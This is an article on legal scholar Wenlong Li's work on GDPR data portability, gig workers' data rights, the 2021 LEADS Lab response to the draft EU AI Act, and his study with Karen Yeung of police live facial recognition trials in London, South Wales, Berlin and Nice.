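# Wenlong Li: career and research in data and AI law

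## Education, career and doctoral work on data portability

Wenlong Li is a legal scholar who works on data protection and AI regulation in the European Union, the United Kingdom and China. Since 2025 he has been a research professor at Zhejiang University in Hangzhou. He co-wrote a 2021 response to the EU's proposed law on AI and, with the legal scholar Karen Yeung, a study of police trials of live facial recognition. Li came to AI regulation from data protection law. Much of what regulators can demand of AI systems rests on data protection rules older than any AI statute, because these systems learn from personal data and make judgements about the people it describes.

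Three laws recur in his work. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since May 2018, governs the use of personal data and gives people rights against organisations that hold data about them. China's Personal Information Protection Law (PIPL), in force since November 2021, serves a similar purpose. The EU's AI Act, which the European Commission proposed in April 2021 and the EU adopted in 2024, sets requirements for AI systems according to the risk they pose.

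### Career

Li studied law at the University of Political Science and Law in China, where he earned a first degree in 2012 and a master's in law and journalism in 2015. He also worked as a researcher at Tencent's internet and society institute from June 2014 to September 2015, according to his Aston University staff profile, the source for most of these dates. He then went to the University of Edinburgh, where he received a doctorate in information technology law in November 2019.

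In February 2020 he joined the University of Birmingham as a postdoctoral fellow and co-founded the LEADS Lab (Legal, Ethical and Accountable Digital Society), the research group that Yeung heads. He left for industry after two years. He was a senior researcher at Alibaba from February 2022 to October 2023, then research lead in the privacy and data protection office at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, until November 2024. According to a biography from Edinburgh's Centre for Data, Culture & Society, his work at ByteDance covered generative AI governance, child protection and the law of privacy-enhancing technologies. Aston hired him as a lecturer in law in November 2024.

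Li probably moved from Aston to Zhejiang between April and autumn 2025, though the date is uncertain because papers can carry outdated affiliations. *Mapping the Empirical Literature of the GDPR's (In-)Effectiveness*, a working paper of April 2025, lists him at Aston, while the facial recognition article, published later that year, lists him at Zhejiang. Aston's profile still shows him in post. His author page at the journal Internet Policy Review places him at Zhejiang and adds that he is helping to develop China's national standards on anonymisation.

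### The question of the thesis

Li's doctoral thesis, *Data portability as a new means of data protection?* (2019), concerns Article 20 of the GDPR, which created the right to data portability. This right lets people obtain the personal data they have provided to one organisation and take it to another. It covers only data processed by automated means on the legal basis of consent or a contract. The organisation must provide the data in a "structured, commonly used and machine-readable format" and, if the person asks and it is technically feasible, send it directly to the other organisation.

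Data portability clearly benefits rival companies and customers who would otherwise feel stuck. Before the GDPR, it belonged to competition law as a remedy for lock-in, as Wong and Henderson (2019) note in *The Right to Data Portability in Practice*. The reason for including it in a data protection statute is less obvious, because copying someone's data to a second company does not appear to protect it.

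The Article 29 Working Party, the EU's advisory body on data protection, said in its *Guidelines on the right to data portability* (2016) that the right's primary aim was to strengthen people's control over their data, and insisted that the GDPR regulates personal data "and not competition". Graef, Husovec and Purtova, however, argued in *Data portability and data control* that the right fits poorly with data protection as a fundamental right, since Article 20 applies regardless of what anyone does with the data once it has moved.

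Li examined the dispute by asking whether the right is legitimate within data protection law, whether it is coherent with the rest of that law, and whether it adds anything. The first of his six chapters maps the portability schemes that companies, governments and legislatures set up between 1995 and 2019. The second applies his three tests to Article 20 itself. The third covers the free movement of personal data between member states, which has always been a purpose of EU data protection law alongside protecting that data. Portability is much easier to defend on free movement grounds. The chapter also examines whether the right may serve consumer welfare, the goal that consumer law and competition law share. Li addressed the same problem in *Navigating the right to data portability in the EU's GDPR*, which won a student essay prize in 2019.

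Li's answer to the main question is guarded. He argues that portability protects data indirectly, by channelling it into other systems "where our data is supposedly better protected". If the second system is no safer than the first, the right has only produced another copy, because porting data does not erase the original, as the Working Party made clear. The thesis therefore ends, in its sixth chapter, with a survey of two decades of technology designed to put users in charge of their own data, and Li considers how far these systems and the law could work together. Others have since doubted that such systems can do what is expected of them. Janssen, Cobbe and Singh (2020) asked in the subtitle of *Personal information management systems* whether the idea is a "user-centric privacy utopia".

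### Changing music services

The fourth and fifth chapters deal with obstacles to transferring data. For example, a listener might want to switch from one music streaming service to another. The old service holds playlists the listener made, a log of every track played, and a profile its software has inferred from that log, perhaps including a prediction that the listener likes slow piano music late at night and will cancel if the price goes up.

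The playlists are portable, since the listener clearly provided them. The log is less clear, because the listener doesn't enter it directly. The Working Party read "provided" broadly, to include data that a person's use of a service generates, and gave a history of listened tracks as an example. That reading was contentious. The EU's data protection supervisor told Canadian parliamentarians in June 2017 that such data lay in "an area of limbo" which the Working Party had decided to bring within the right (openparliament.ca, 2017). The profile is not portable, because the Working Party's guidance excludes data that a company infers or derives through its own analysis.

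So the listener can take the log of plays, but not the profile that made the old service feel personal. The new service can compute its own profile from the log. Under the guidelines, however, it doesn't have to accept the log, and if the old service never kept a record of plays, there is nothing to port.

The profile also involves the company's own rights. Li's fourth chapter covers intellectual property, trade secrets and the legal protection of databases, any of which a company might raise against a request. He argues that a rough line, with grey areas along it, separates data covered by data protection law from data covered by these other rights. In the music case, the line would run somewhere between the log and the profile. A count of skipped tracks might fall on either side, because it records what the listener did but may also reveal what the service has learned to measure. Article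 20 says only that portability must not harm "the rights and freedoms of others", so the competing rights have to be balanced, and the chapter examines the rules for doing so.

Those "others" include other users. Li had dealt with one such conflict earlier, in *A tale of two rights* (2018), an article on portability and the right to be forgotten (the GDPR right to have data erased). Wong and Henderson cite it for the problem of "multiple linking", where one dataset concerns two or more people. For example, if two friends built a playlist together and one wants it erased while the other wants to move it to another service, the right to erasure may override portability.

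The fifth chapter is about interoperability, the capacity of one system to use what another sends. The GDPR encourages interoperable formats but does not oblige companies to run compatible systems. Li borrows from data science to build a model in which interoperability depends on layers of specifications, then reorganizes the EU guidelines so that each legal question is matched to the layer where it arises. The listener's file shows why this is useful. The new service may be able to open the file but not know whether a column headed "count" means plays or skips. Even if it understands every column, the track numbers may refer only to the old service's catalogue. A rule about file formats helps the new service open the file but solves neither of these problems.

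### Wong and Henderson's 230 requests

By the time Li finished his doctoral work, Wong and Henderson, two computer scientists at the University of St Andrews, had tested how organisations respond when somebody invokes Article 20 of the GDPR. Starting on 25 May 2018, the day the GDPR took effect, they emailed portability requests to 230 organisations that held data about Wong, including publishers, software firms, clothing shops and a bank. The organisations did not know that the requests were for research. They stopped collecting data on 26 August.

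By then 172 organisations, or 74.8%, had completed the request, with a median response time of 19 days. That count includes 32 that said they held nothing beyond an email address and past correspondence, so only about 140 provided any data. Of the rest, 33 never answered, and 25 answered once and then ignored a reminder. A few organisations confused the request with a different GDPR right, such as access or erasure.

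The files support Li's concern with layers. Spreadsheets and other tabular files were the most common, and good ones had labelled columns and consistently formatted dates. But some organisations sent screenshots, and the bank sent paper scans of tables that it could have exported directly. Even an Excel file could fail the legal test if it spread related data over several sheets, because software would not detect the connections. Wong and Henderson concluded that the law and the official guidance were too vague for organisations to comply adequately, and proposed more technical definitions.

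The study provides only limited evidence on the thesis as a whole. It had one requester, took place in the first three months of the law, and examined the form of the files but not their content. More importantly, it tested only the right to receive data. No data was sent on to a second service, so the results cannot show whether data ends up better protected there. They do show that exercising a right justified as protection can expose personal data. Eighty-eight organisations asked for further personal data to verify the requester's identity, in some cases photographic identification with proof of address, and one reply contained other people's personal data.

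### The 2022 chapter and the law in 2026

Li returned to the subject in *Between incrementalism and revolution* (2022), a chapter in a research handbook on EU data protection law. By then both the EU and the UK, which had left the Union in 2020, had plans to make portability more useful. Li argues that political compromise unduly constrained the right when the GDPR was drafted. He expected both jurisdictions to lift those constraints without rewriting the GDPR's provisions, but in very different ways. In his view, the EU could revive the right only by leaving its "conceptual maze" and attending to what consumers need. He credits the UK with starting from consumers, but thinks its approach also creates a slippery slope towards weaker protection.

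The general direction has proved right. The EU's Digital Markets Act, which applies to the largest platforms, goes well beyond Article 20 of the GDPR. According to the law firm Freshfields, it extends portability to business users and non-personal data, and requires continuous, real-time access through free tools. A new service could therefore follow the listener's account as it changes, whereas under the GDPR the listener gets a file some weeks later. The Commission had proposed the Act before Li wrote, so he was drawing on existing plans more than predicting them.

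The EU's rules on data portability still seem hard to navigate. In *Get smart*, its 2026 overview of portability, the law firm Slaughter and May warns that one digital platform could face overlapping schemes under the Digital Markets Act, the UK's own digital markets statute and a proposed British "smart data" scheme, in addition to the GDPR. *What if you move on from your AI companion?* applies portability to a newer kind of product, autonomous AI agents, starting from a film character who wants to exchange one AI companion for another. Much of such a companion's value presumably comes from what it infers about its user, and Article 20 of the GDPR does not cover inferred data.

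Li's warning about the UK has come true only in part, if at all. A draft of his chapter dates from July 2021, and that September the government published a consultation on data reform that gave some support to his concern. Worker Info Exchange, a group that helps gig workers obtain their data, objected that the proposals would allow employers to charge for access requests and give employers more discretion over whether to respond, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. *Post Brexit UK Data Protection*, a study written while the reforms were still proposals, found that ministers had later dropped many of the more radical ideas and that only a few of the remaining changes would depart significantly from the GDPR.

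The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 changed data protection law and introduced what Slaughter and May call new smart data initiatives. In 2026 the UK government was consulting on data intermediaries, with the stated aim of improving portability and supporting economic growth. The UK GDPR remains the basis for people's rights. The emphasis on consumers and markets that Li described is still there, though the shift has so far been milder than he feared.

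### Gig workers' data

While finishing the doctorate, Li also worked on a project titled "How the GDPR Can Be Leveraged to Ensure Protections for Gig Workers", which used Deliveroo food delivery riders in Edinburgh as its case study. *Vulnerable Workers* (Li and Gregory, 2019), a submission to the UK government's review of smart data, proposed extending the smart data scheme to platform labour and treating gig workers as a priority group.

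*Restoring Gig Workers to Power*, a January 2020 presentation by Gallagher, Li and Gregory, sets out the legal argument. It begins with what riders wanted to know: how the platform used data to assign jobs, how it tracked them during a shift, and how "performance statistics" could lead to a worker's removal from the app. Several EU laws let people retrieve data from platforms, but they were drafted with consumers or business users in mind, and it is not clear that a courier is either. The presentation therefore asks in what legal capacity a rider can make a claim, and for what. Asking for GPS traces and trip ratings is different from asking for an explanation of the algorithm, which faces the same limit as the music service's profile.

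A later talk from the project, which the University of Edinburgh hosts, sets out a strategy for riders. Within a platform, they could use GDPR rights to gather evidence and contest automated decisions. To switch platforms or work for several at once, they would need portability and interoperability. Riders across platforms could also pool their data to study their working conditions, which the speakers call "data-driven worker science".

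Parts of this have since been tested in court. Uber and Ola drivers brought data claims in Amsterdam, and in *Data Subject Rights as a Tool for Platform Worker Resistance*, Li and Toh (2023) examined the first rulings. They found errors that they thought the appeal should correct, and argued that courts are distinctively placed to remove procedural barriers for workers. In April 2023 the appeal court found largely for the drivers and held that the companies could not use trade secrets to deny them their data (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *Drivers in Europe net big data rights win against Uber and Ola*, 2023). The case concerned access more than portability, but it bears directly on the conflict in the fourth chapter of Li's thesis.

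Worker science has had a more modest test. The European Centre for Social Welfare Policy and Research (2025) studied couriers' GDPR requests and found that many couriers doubted the companies had sent all their data. Its researchers then used workers' data to check whether companies were following the collective agreement for bicycle couriers. They found no violations, but judged that the method could be used to monitor such agreements.

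## The 2021 response to the EU's proposed AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 and took public comments until August. The LEADS Lab, the Birmingham research group that Li co-founded, submitted *How the EU Can Achieve Legally Trustworthy AI* (Smuha, Ahmed-Rengers and colleagues, 2021). The paper welcomed the idea of binding rules but argued that the draft did too little for the people AI systems affect.

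The response has seven authors. Karen Yeung headed the lab, and Nathalie Smuha was a visiting legal researcher from KU Leuven. Emma Ahmed-Rengers and James MacLaren were doctoral researchers, and Adam Harkens, Riccardo Piselli and Li were postdoctoral researchers. The seven did not say who wrote which part, so the arguments should be attributed to all of them.

Smuha and Yeung had both worked with the expert group that the Commission set up in 2018 to write voluntary ethics guidelines for AI. Yeung was one of its 52 members, about half of whom came from industry, and Smuha coordinated the group until July 2019, as they mention in a later book chapter, *The European Union's AI Act*. The guidelines, published in April 2019, defined trustworthy AI as lawful, ethical and robust, but covered only ethics and robustness. The group deliberately left out the question of whether lawful AI would need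 new laws, but called for new legal safeguards in separate policy recommendations that June.

### What "lawful" should mean

The authors proposed a standard for the law itself, which they called Legally Trustworthy AI. Under this standard, regulation must secure fundamental rights, the rule of law and democracy, and must not permit AI systems that undermine them. They thought the simplest reading of "lawful", that a system breaks no law, was too weak because existing law may not deal with what AI can do.

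Fundamental rights are legally protected basic rights, such as privacy and non-discrimination. The authors argued that to protect them, the law has to assign responsibility for the harms and wrongs that AI causes. A wrong can occur without measurable harm, for instance when software secretly sorts passers-by by their presumed religion.

The rule of law requires effective enforcement. Authorities need the power to investigate, victims need a court that can give them a remedy, and the new rules have to be consistent with existing ones such as the GDPR. Democracy requires that people have a say in the rules and know enough about the systems affecting them to challenge their use.

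### The Commission's draft

The draft sorted AI systems by risk. It banned a few practices, such as social scoring by public authorities. High-risk systems included AI in products that already need safety checks, such as medical devices, and a list of uses in eight areas, among them education, employment, policing and migration. The companies that develop these systems, called providers, would have to manage risks, check their data, keep logs and make human oversight possible. For chatbots and a few other systems, the only duty was to tell people that they were dealing with AI, and there were no new duties for the rest.

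The response approved of much of this. The Commission's 2020 white paper had distinguished only between high-risk systems and all others, and had contained no bans. The response also praised the planned public database of high-risk systems, the compulsory logs, and a rule that an organisation which uses a system for a new purpose takes on the provider's duties. It welcomed the Commission's acceptance that voluntary self-regulation offers too little protection.

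### Who decides that a risk is acceptable

They objected mainly that the draft treated fundamental rights as one more risk for a company to manage. In European human rights law, a few rights, such as freedom from torture, allow no exceptions. Anyone who wants to interfere with the others must show that the interference has a legal basis and a legitimate purpose, and is necessary and proportionate. An independent body, usually a court, then decides whether they have shown this.

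Under Article 9 of the draft Act, the provider instead identified the risks of its own system, reduced them, and judged whether the remaining risk was "acceptable". The provider had to tell its customer about the remaining risk, but nobody had to consult the people on whom the customer would use the system.

One example in the response is software that predicts which teenagers might reoffend, so that they can receive therapy. In practice the scores also affect access to welfare benefits and education, even for teenagers with no criminal conviction. A court could find this disproportionate. Under the draft Act, it was unclear whether this would count as misuse, and much of the judgement would fall to a software company with a commercial interest in the product and probably little experience of human rights law.

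The response also criticised the list of high-risk uses. The Commission could add uses only within the eight areas, so it could not add high-frequency trading, which can destabilise markets. The list also left out software that sends police to supposed crime hotspots, because its policing entries covered only predictions about individuals. Extra patrols affect the people who live in a hotspot whether or not the software holds data about them.

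### Enforcement and the public's say

Most providers of high-risk systems would assess their own compliance and then attach the CE mark, which also appears on toys and electrical goods. The authors doubted that the mark proves much. They cited the PIP scandal, in which a manufacturer sold more than 400,000 breast implants filled with cheap industrial silicone under a CE mark.

The example is slightly awkward for their argument because an independent certifier had approved the implants, so it doesn't show that outside checks work better than self-assessment. Smuha and Yeung's later chapter explains that the certifier had to audit the company's quality management system but did not have to inspect the implants. An outside check is therefore useful if somebody examines the product. The 2021 response had identified the same weakness in the draft Act, which let authorities test an AI system only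 when its paperwork was inconclusive.

The draft Act gave almost no role to people harmed by an AI system. Unlike the GDPR, it did not let them complain to a regulator or go to court. Its transparency rules mostly benefited the organisations that bought AI systems, so they gave a rejected job applicant no right to learn how the hiring software worked. The response called for a complaints procedure, a right of redress, and a right not to be subjected to banned or non-compliant systems.

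The draft also left much of the detail to technical standards, which two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC, were likely to write. Consumer and civil society groups usually lack the money and expertise to take much part in the committees that do this work. Some of the questions are political. For example, the draft required "appropriate" training data without settling whether the data should represent the whole population or only the groups that the system will judge, and the answer could affect which people the system misjudges. The response called for public interest groups to be involved in the standards and for public consultation whenever the Commission changed the high-risk list.

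### Emotion recognition

Emotion recognition software is designed to infer what people feel from their faces, voices or bodies. Under the 2021 draft, most organisations using it only had to tell people they were using it. The duties for high-risk systems applied when police or migration authorities used it. A study supporting the Commission's own impact assessment had called the technology unproven.

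Smuha and colleagues recommended a ban, without exceptions, on the use of emotion recognition by police and other public authorities with coercive powers. They argued that interference with a right has to be necessary, and that a pseudoscientific technique cannot be necessary for police work. They added that reading everyone's emotional state would be too intrusive even if the software worked. They said all other uses should count as at least high-risk.

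| Who uses it | 2021 draft | Smuha and colleagues | Adopted Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police | High-risk | Ban | High-risk |
| An employer | Disclosure, plus high-risk duties if it monitors staff performance | At least high-risk | Ban |
| A shop | Disclosure | At least high-risk | High-risk |

The adopted Act nearly reverses their recommendation. It bans emotion recognition at work and in education, where they had asked only for high-risk status as a minimum. The European Parliament added that ban in June 2023. Police may still use the software, perhaps to judge whether a suspect is nervous, and they don't have to tell the people concerned if the law permits its use against crime. This difference is hard to defend on the authors' reasoning, since the software is no more reliable in a police station and a mistake there can deprive someone of their liberty.

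### What the adopted Act changed

The list of bans had grown by the time the EU adopted the Act in 2024, as Smuha and Yeung describe. It includes untargeted scraping of facial images to build recognition databases, and the use of biometric data to infer traits such as religion or sexual orientation. The ban on social scoring now extends beyond public authorities, as the LEADS Lab authors had suggested.

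The AI Act kept the draft's ban on live facial recognition by police in public places, with exceptions. The 2021 response had said that the ban in the draft "barely deserves its title". Parliament tried to remove the exceptions but failed. The Commission still cannot add new bans by itself, although the response had wanted it to have that power after consultation.

Unlike the draft, the Act requires a fundamental rights impact assessment. Before using a high-risk system, public bodies and private companies that provide public services must assess how it may affect people's rights. This comes fairly close to the authors' demand for a plain-language justification of any interference with rights. But they had wanted providers to carry out the assessment, with the result open to independent review. Smuha and Yeung expect it to become a box-ticking exercise, partly because the Act provides for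 an automated tool to simplify it.

Individuals gained two rights. Anyone who believes an organisation has broken the Act can complain to a supervisory authority. People can also ask for an explanation when a decision based on most kinds of listed high-risk system significantly affects them, and the organisation must then explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The rejected job applicant could now learn that software had ranked the applications and what counted against theirs, but still lacks the broader right of redress that the 2021 response proposed. National or EU law can also make exceptions to the right to an explanation.

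They got almost nothing they wanted on conformity assessment. Only certain biometric systems need an outside check before they go on sale, much as in the draft. The final text is weaker in one respect, because a provider whose system is on the high-risk list can now decide that it poses no significant risk and is exempt from the high-risk requirements. The provider has to justify this decision and register the system, and the Commission can overrule it.

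### What applies in December 2026

The EU postponed many of these duties before they took effect by amending the Act in 2026 through a package known as the Digital Omnibus. According to Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, the requirements for the listed high-risk uses now start on 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than planned. Their content, including risk management and human oversight, has not changed. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, lists 2028 as the year the Act is expected to take full effect.

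The original bans have applied since February 2025 and the disclosure duties since 2 August 2026. The Act therefore currently requires the shop that reads its customers' emotions to tell them so, which is roughly what the 2021 draft would have required. The right to an explanation will probably matter little until the high-risk rules apply, because both depend on the same list.

The Omnibus also made some rules stricter. ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation*, a commentary from a research project, reports new restrictions on intimate deepfakes made without consent and on AI-generated child sexual abuse material. The legislature can evidently respond to new abuses, but it had to amend the Act to do so, and the procedure proposed in the 2021 response might have been quicker.

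### The case for the Commission's approach

The Commission had limited room to do what the authors wanted, because the EU can legislate only where its treaties give it the power. The AI Act rests mainly on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which allows common rules for the single market. Some of the rules on biometrics also rest on Article 16, which concerns data protection. A general code of rights against AI might go beyond both. Smuha and Yeung themselves think it uncertain whether these articles can support rules for the public sector or aims unrelated to the market, and they see a risk that a court could annul parts of the Act. On this view, the Act treats AI as a product partly because the EU could not otherwise have passed it.

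The seven authors acknowledged in their introduction that some of their amendments might be impossible on the proposal's legal basis, and asked the Commission to put those in another law if necessary. They also chose not to assess the draft against EU constitutional law, so their long list of recommendations doesn't separate the feasible ones from the rest. Still, the final Act included rights to complain and to receive an explanation on the same legal basis, so leaving them out of the draft was at least partly a choice.

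The product-safety model also has merits. Since 1985 the EU has used it to set essential requirements in law and leave the technical details to standards. This approach replaced detailed, often unwieldy technical legislation, and it lets a company sell across the single market under one set of rules. The model is also based on the assumption that firms understand their own systems better than any regulator.

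The most serious practical difficulty with the proposals is probably that independent review before sale would need many people who understand both software and human rights law. The authors noted that, three years after the GDPR took effect, a lack of resources had weakened its protection. They asked for proper funding and staff but did not estimate how much their proposals would require.

Compliance would also cost companies an extra €23,850 to €40,400 per system for certain high-risk systems, according to a Commission estimate reported by Mills (2026) in *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027*. That is modest for software with customers across Europe but could burden a small firm with only a few, and more outside checks would presumably add to it. Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the Act overregulates and that its requirements for high-risk systems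 are already excessive. Raposo considers the Omnibus mostly cosmetic, a way for Brussels to gain time.

### Smuha and Yeung's later verdict

Smuha and Yeung, two of the seven authors, disagree with that diagnosis in a chapter they wrote after the EU adopted the Act. Li had left Birmingham by then and did not take part, so the chapter should not be read as his opinion. Smuha and Yeung applaud the decision to regulate AI by law but find it hard to conclude that the Act offers much more than "motherhood and apple pie", meaning principles that nobody opposes. Given how the EU intends to enforce the Act, they expect those principles to remain mostly aspirations.

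Much of the response's argument concerns standards. A provider that follows an official European standard is presumed to comply with the Act, and anyone who disagrees has to prove otherwise. Companies therefore have a strong reason to use the standards, which will in practice determine how much protection people get. CENELEC's rules call for "objectively verifiable requirements and test methods". Such tests work for the strength of a cable, but Smuha and Yeung doubt that anyone can measure a risk to freedom of expression this way, because whether an interference is justified depends on the particular case. The engineers who write standards also tend to know little about human rights law.

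Their evidence against self-assessment is less convincing. They cite a 2018 study by Larson and Jordan, which found that over two years toy recalls were 9 to 20 times more frequent in the EU, where manufacturers certify their own toys, than in the United States, which requires independent testing. More recalls may mean that more bad toys reach the shops or that inspectors catch more of them. Toy recalls are also only a rough guide to how self-assessment would work for software that screens job applicants.

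Smuha and Yeung expect older laws, including the GDPR, to become even more important in protecting people from AI. They also wrote that evidence of the Act's effectiveness would not be available until the end of 2026. Because of the postponement, evidence for the listed high-risk systems will not be available until 2028 at the earliest.

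## The study of police facial recognition trials

European police forces tested live facial recognition on the public years before the EU had a law on AI. The software compares the faces of passers-by with a watchlist and alerts officers to a likely match. In *From ‘wild west’ to ‘responsible’ AI testing ‘in-the-wild’* (2025), Yeung and Li examined trials in London, South Wales, Berlin and Nice between 2016 and 2020. They concluded that none of these trials produced clear evidence that the technology helps police find suspects more efficiently.

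The article began as a keynote address that Yeung gave at the online conference of the journal Data & Policy on 15 September 2021, while Li was still at Birmingham. The journal received the manuscript in October 2024, accepted it in June 2025 and published it later that year. Li carried out the detailed case studies. Yeung devised the framework, developed the arguments from the cases and wrote the first draft, which they then revised together.

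### What makes a trial responsible

Yeung and Li argue that anyone who tests AI on the public has epistemic, ethical and legal responsibilities. The epistemic one is to run a trial that can produce reliable knowledge. The organisers should decide beforehand what they want to find out, what data they need and what result would count as success. Otherwise they can call almost any result a success.

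Those who run the trials have an ethical duty to protect people from harm, which usually means asking for informed consent. They also have to comply with privacy, data protection and equality law. The article treats this legal duty as a separate requirement because a trial can violate someone's rights without causing visible injury.

The article also distinguishes functional performance, which is how well the software matches faces, from operational effectiveness, which is whether using it helps the police do their job. Accurate software may achieve little if officers lose the person in a crowd, or if nobody on the watchlist walks past.

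### Volunteers in Berlin and Nice

The Berlin trial ran at Südkreuz railway station from August 2017 to July 2018. The German federal police and the rail operator Deutsche Bahn compared software from three suppliers, using 312 volunteers in the first phase and 201 in the second. Each volunteer carried a transmitter, so the organisers knew when one walked past a camera and could count the faces the software missed.

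The trial was well designed but poorly evaluated. The interior ministry never defined success, then announced an accuracy of 80%. Yeung and Li cite research that puts the real rate between 12% and 65.8%. Consent was also incomplete. The organisers didn't tell volunteers that the transmitters recorded their speed and temperature, and ordinary passengers had to notice the signs and choose another route to avoid the cameras. In January 2020 the ministry decided not to install the software for now and to add more ordinary cameras instead.

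The trial in Nice ran for three days during the February 2019 carnival. A supplier lent its software for free, and the watchlist held eight volunteers, including one in disguise and one whose photograph was 40 years old. If the software failed to recognise one volunteer, the result would change by about 12 percentage points. The cameras stood at entrance gates, where security checks slowed the crowd, so the results give little indication of how the software would perform on an open street. The city declared the trial a success in its report.

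### The London figures

London's Metropolitan Police (the Met) ran ten trials between August 2016 and February 2019 with NeoFace, made by the Japanese company NEC. Most were at events or in busy shopping areas, but one was at a ferry port on the Humber. Yeung and Li doubt that "trial" is the right word, because the Met was looking for people it actually wanted and arrested some of them.

By their count, officers engaged 27 people after an alert. Ten were correctly matched to the watchlist, and nine were arrested. In the other 17 cases (63%), officers approached someone without confirming a match.

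The article also gives a total of about 18,260 faces scanned, which would mean roughly one arrest per 2,000 faces. That total must be too low, because the cameras scanned more people than that at just two of the trials. *Face Recognition* (2024), a paper that proposes a method for deciding when police should use the technology, gives figures for both from the Met's report. The cameras scanned about 10,000 people at one trial in Stratford, east London, and 10,100 at the second trial in Romford, on the city's eastern edge. That Romford trial led to three arrests, or about one per 3,400 faces.

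The number of arrests is also uncertain. According to a Home Office answer to a parliamentary question, reproduced by Parallel Parliament, there were eight. The alleged offences included rape, robbery and firing a gun, and two of the arrests had led to convictions by the time of the answer. The Met had spent £240,000 on software and equipment, or £30,000 per arrest, although it could reuse the equipment. It had no record of staff costs.

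Yeung and Li attribute the later arrests partly to larger watchlists, but their figures conflict. They say that eight of the nine arrests came in the last few trials, but also that two came before the watchlists grew, which would leave seven. The best check is the *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service’s Trial of Live Facial Recognition Technology* (2019) by Fussey and Murray, a sociologist and a human rights lawyer at the University of Essex who observed the last six trials.

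| Trial | People on watchlist | Alerts | Matches confirmed as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stratford, June 2018 | 489 | 5 | 0 |
| Stratford, July 2018 | 306 | 1 | 0 |
| Soho, 17 December 2018 | 2,226 | 5 | 1 |
| Soho, 18 December 2018 | 2,226 | 9 | 1 |
| Romford, January 2019 | 2,401 | 10 | 3 |
| Romford, February 2019 | 1,996 | 16 | 3 |

These figures count matches rather than arrests, so they are consistent with either version, but they show that the successes came late. Police made at least six arrests in Romford alone, since Computer Weekly reported three from the first trial there. One of those three was of a 15-year-old boy, whom police later released without further action.

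A longer watchlist probably helped, because it gives the software more people to find, but it can't be the whole explanation, since Romford did better than Soho with lists of similar size. Fussey and Murray found no direct relationship between the size of the list and the number of alerts. At the 2017 Notting Hill Carnival, for instance, a list of only 528 people produced 96 alerts.

### Two evaluations of the London trials

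The Met commissioned its own evaluation from the National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute. In its 2020 report, the laboratory concluded that the technology would be an effective policing tool and make London safer. It also found that the trials used resources better than manhunts.

Yeung and Li call the conclusion "methodologically indefensible". The comparison with a manhunt left out the cost of the equipment. Police also mount a manhunt to find one very dangerous person, while many people on the watchlists had no connection to serious crime. The report had no figures for wanted people who walked past unnoticed. Yeung and Li argue that these figures can't be obtained from an operational trial, because nobody knows who was in the crowd.

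That is probably too strong. The Home Office figures exclude "alerts generated by test subjects", so the Met evidently sent some people of known identity past the cameras. It could have recorded each time they passed and estimated how often the software missed a face, even while looking for real suspects.

Fussey and Murray were much more critical than the laboratory. Of the 42 alerts they could analyse, officers considered 26 credible enough to stop someone, and lost four of those people in the crowd. They stopped the other 22, and 14 turned out to be the wrong person. The researchers saw a "presumption to intervene", meaning that officers tended to act on an alert when they should have been questioning it. (Yeung and Li mistakenly attribute the 26 attempted stops to a single trial.)

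Yeung and Li describe a case in which five plain-clothes officers took a 14-year-old black schoolboy, who was walking with his mother, into a side street before discovering that they had the wrong person. Yeung and Li argue that a facial recognition alert alone doesn't give police the reasonable suspicion they legally need to detain someone. Officers may still ask questions, but the person doesn't have to answer.

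At Romford, police fined a man for disorderly behaviour after he covered his face to avoid the cameras, although the Met had told its officers at Stratford that turning away was not suspicious in itself.

Fussey and Murray thought it "highly possible" that a court would find the trials unlawful. No statute explicitly authorised them, and the Met had not properly considered less intrusive alternatives. It also had not set clear criteria for the watchlists, which could include people wanted only for questioning and people the police considered vulnerable. Some entries were out of date, so the software flagged people for serious offences that the courts had already dealt with. Officers then arrested them for lesser offences.

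The researchers credited senior officers with good faith. The Met announced most of the later trials several days ahead, knowing that this would help protesters organise, and let critical politicians into the control room. But it published detailed information only in July 2018, after five trials.

*Face Recognition* weighs the loss of privacy against the harm that a wanted person might do, taking into account how likely that person is to appear and how reliable the software is. For the London trials, this method supports using the cameras only if the watchlist concerns murder, kidnapping, missing people or terrorism. The scores depend heavily on judgement, and the paper had no information on how dangerous the people on the Met's lists were. Without that information, it would be hard to judge whether the trials were proportionate, either with a formula or in court.

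### South Wales and the Bridges judgment

South Wales Police used NeoFace in 69 operational trials between 2017 and 2020, at football matches, concerts and a peaceful protest against the arms trade. The force's watchlists sometimes included poor-quality pictures from social media, which made the software less accurate. Researchers from Cardiff University evaluated the trials but could not say what effect, if any, the trials had on preventing crime.

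Edward Bridges, a privacy campaigner supported by the human rights group Liberty, challenged two of the deployments in court. In 2020 the Court of Appeal accepted that the police's common law powers were a sufficient basis for using the technology. But it found the deployments unlawful because the force's policy left officers too much discretion over where to put the cameras and whom to put on the watchlist.

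The court also found that the force's data protection impact assessment, which the law requires before risky uses of personal data, had wrongly assumed that the cameras did not interfere with privacy. The force had also breached its equality duty by accepting the supplier's assurance that the training data was diverse enough. It had no evidence for this because the supplier would not share the data.

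The court did not decide whether police may use live facial recognition in general, and lawyers and ministers have read the judgment very differently. But the judgment supports Yeung and Li's view that police should assess the legal risks before a trial, when an assessment can still protect the people whose faces will be scanned.

### The comparison with drug trials

Yeung and Li compare these trials with the testing of new medicines. They draw on the statistician David Spiegelhalter, who found that most published studies of medical and policing algorithms test only their accuracy on stored data. Few compare the algorithm with human experts, and very few check whether it does more good than harm in use. A drug company must provide that last kind of evidence before it can sell a medicine.

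This is the most useful idea in the article, though the article leaves the details to future research. A drug trial normally has a comparison group, but none of the four police trials had one. The Met did arrest people suspected of serious crimes, but nobody knows how many the same officers would have found without the cameras. Large teams were also standing by to respond to alerts, which would not happen on an ordinary shift. A better trial might assign the cameras to some days or districts at random and give the others the same number of officers.

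The study has limits of its own. It relied on public sources in English, which was a particular problem for Berlin and Nice, and on cases that had attracted publicity. The authors also say they have considerable sympathy with calls to ban the technology. All four trials had ended by 2020, and the software and police practice have changed since then.

### Police use in 2025 and 2026

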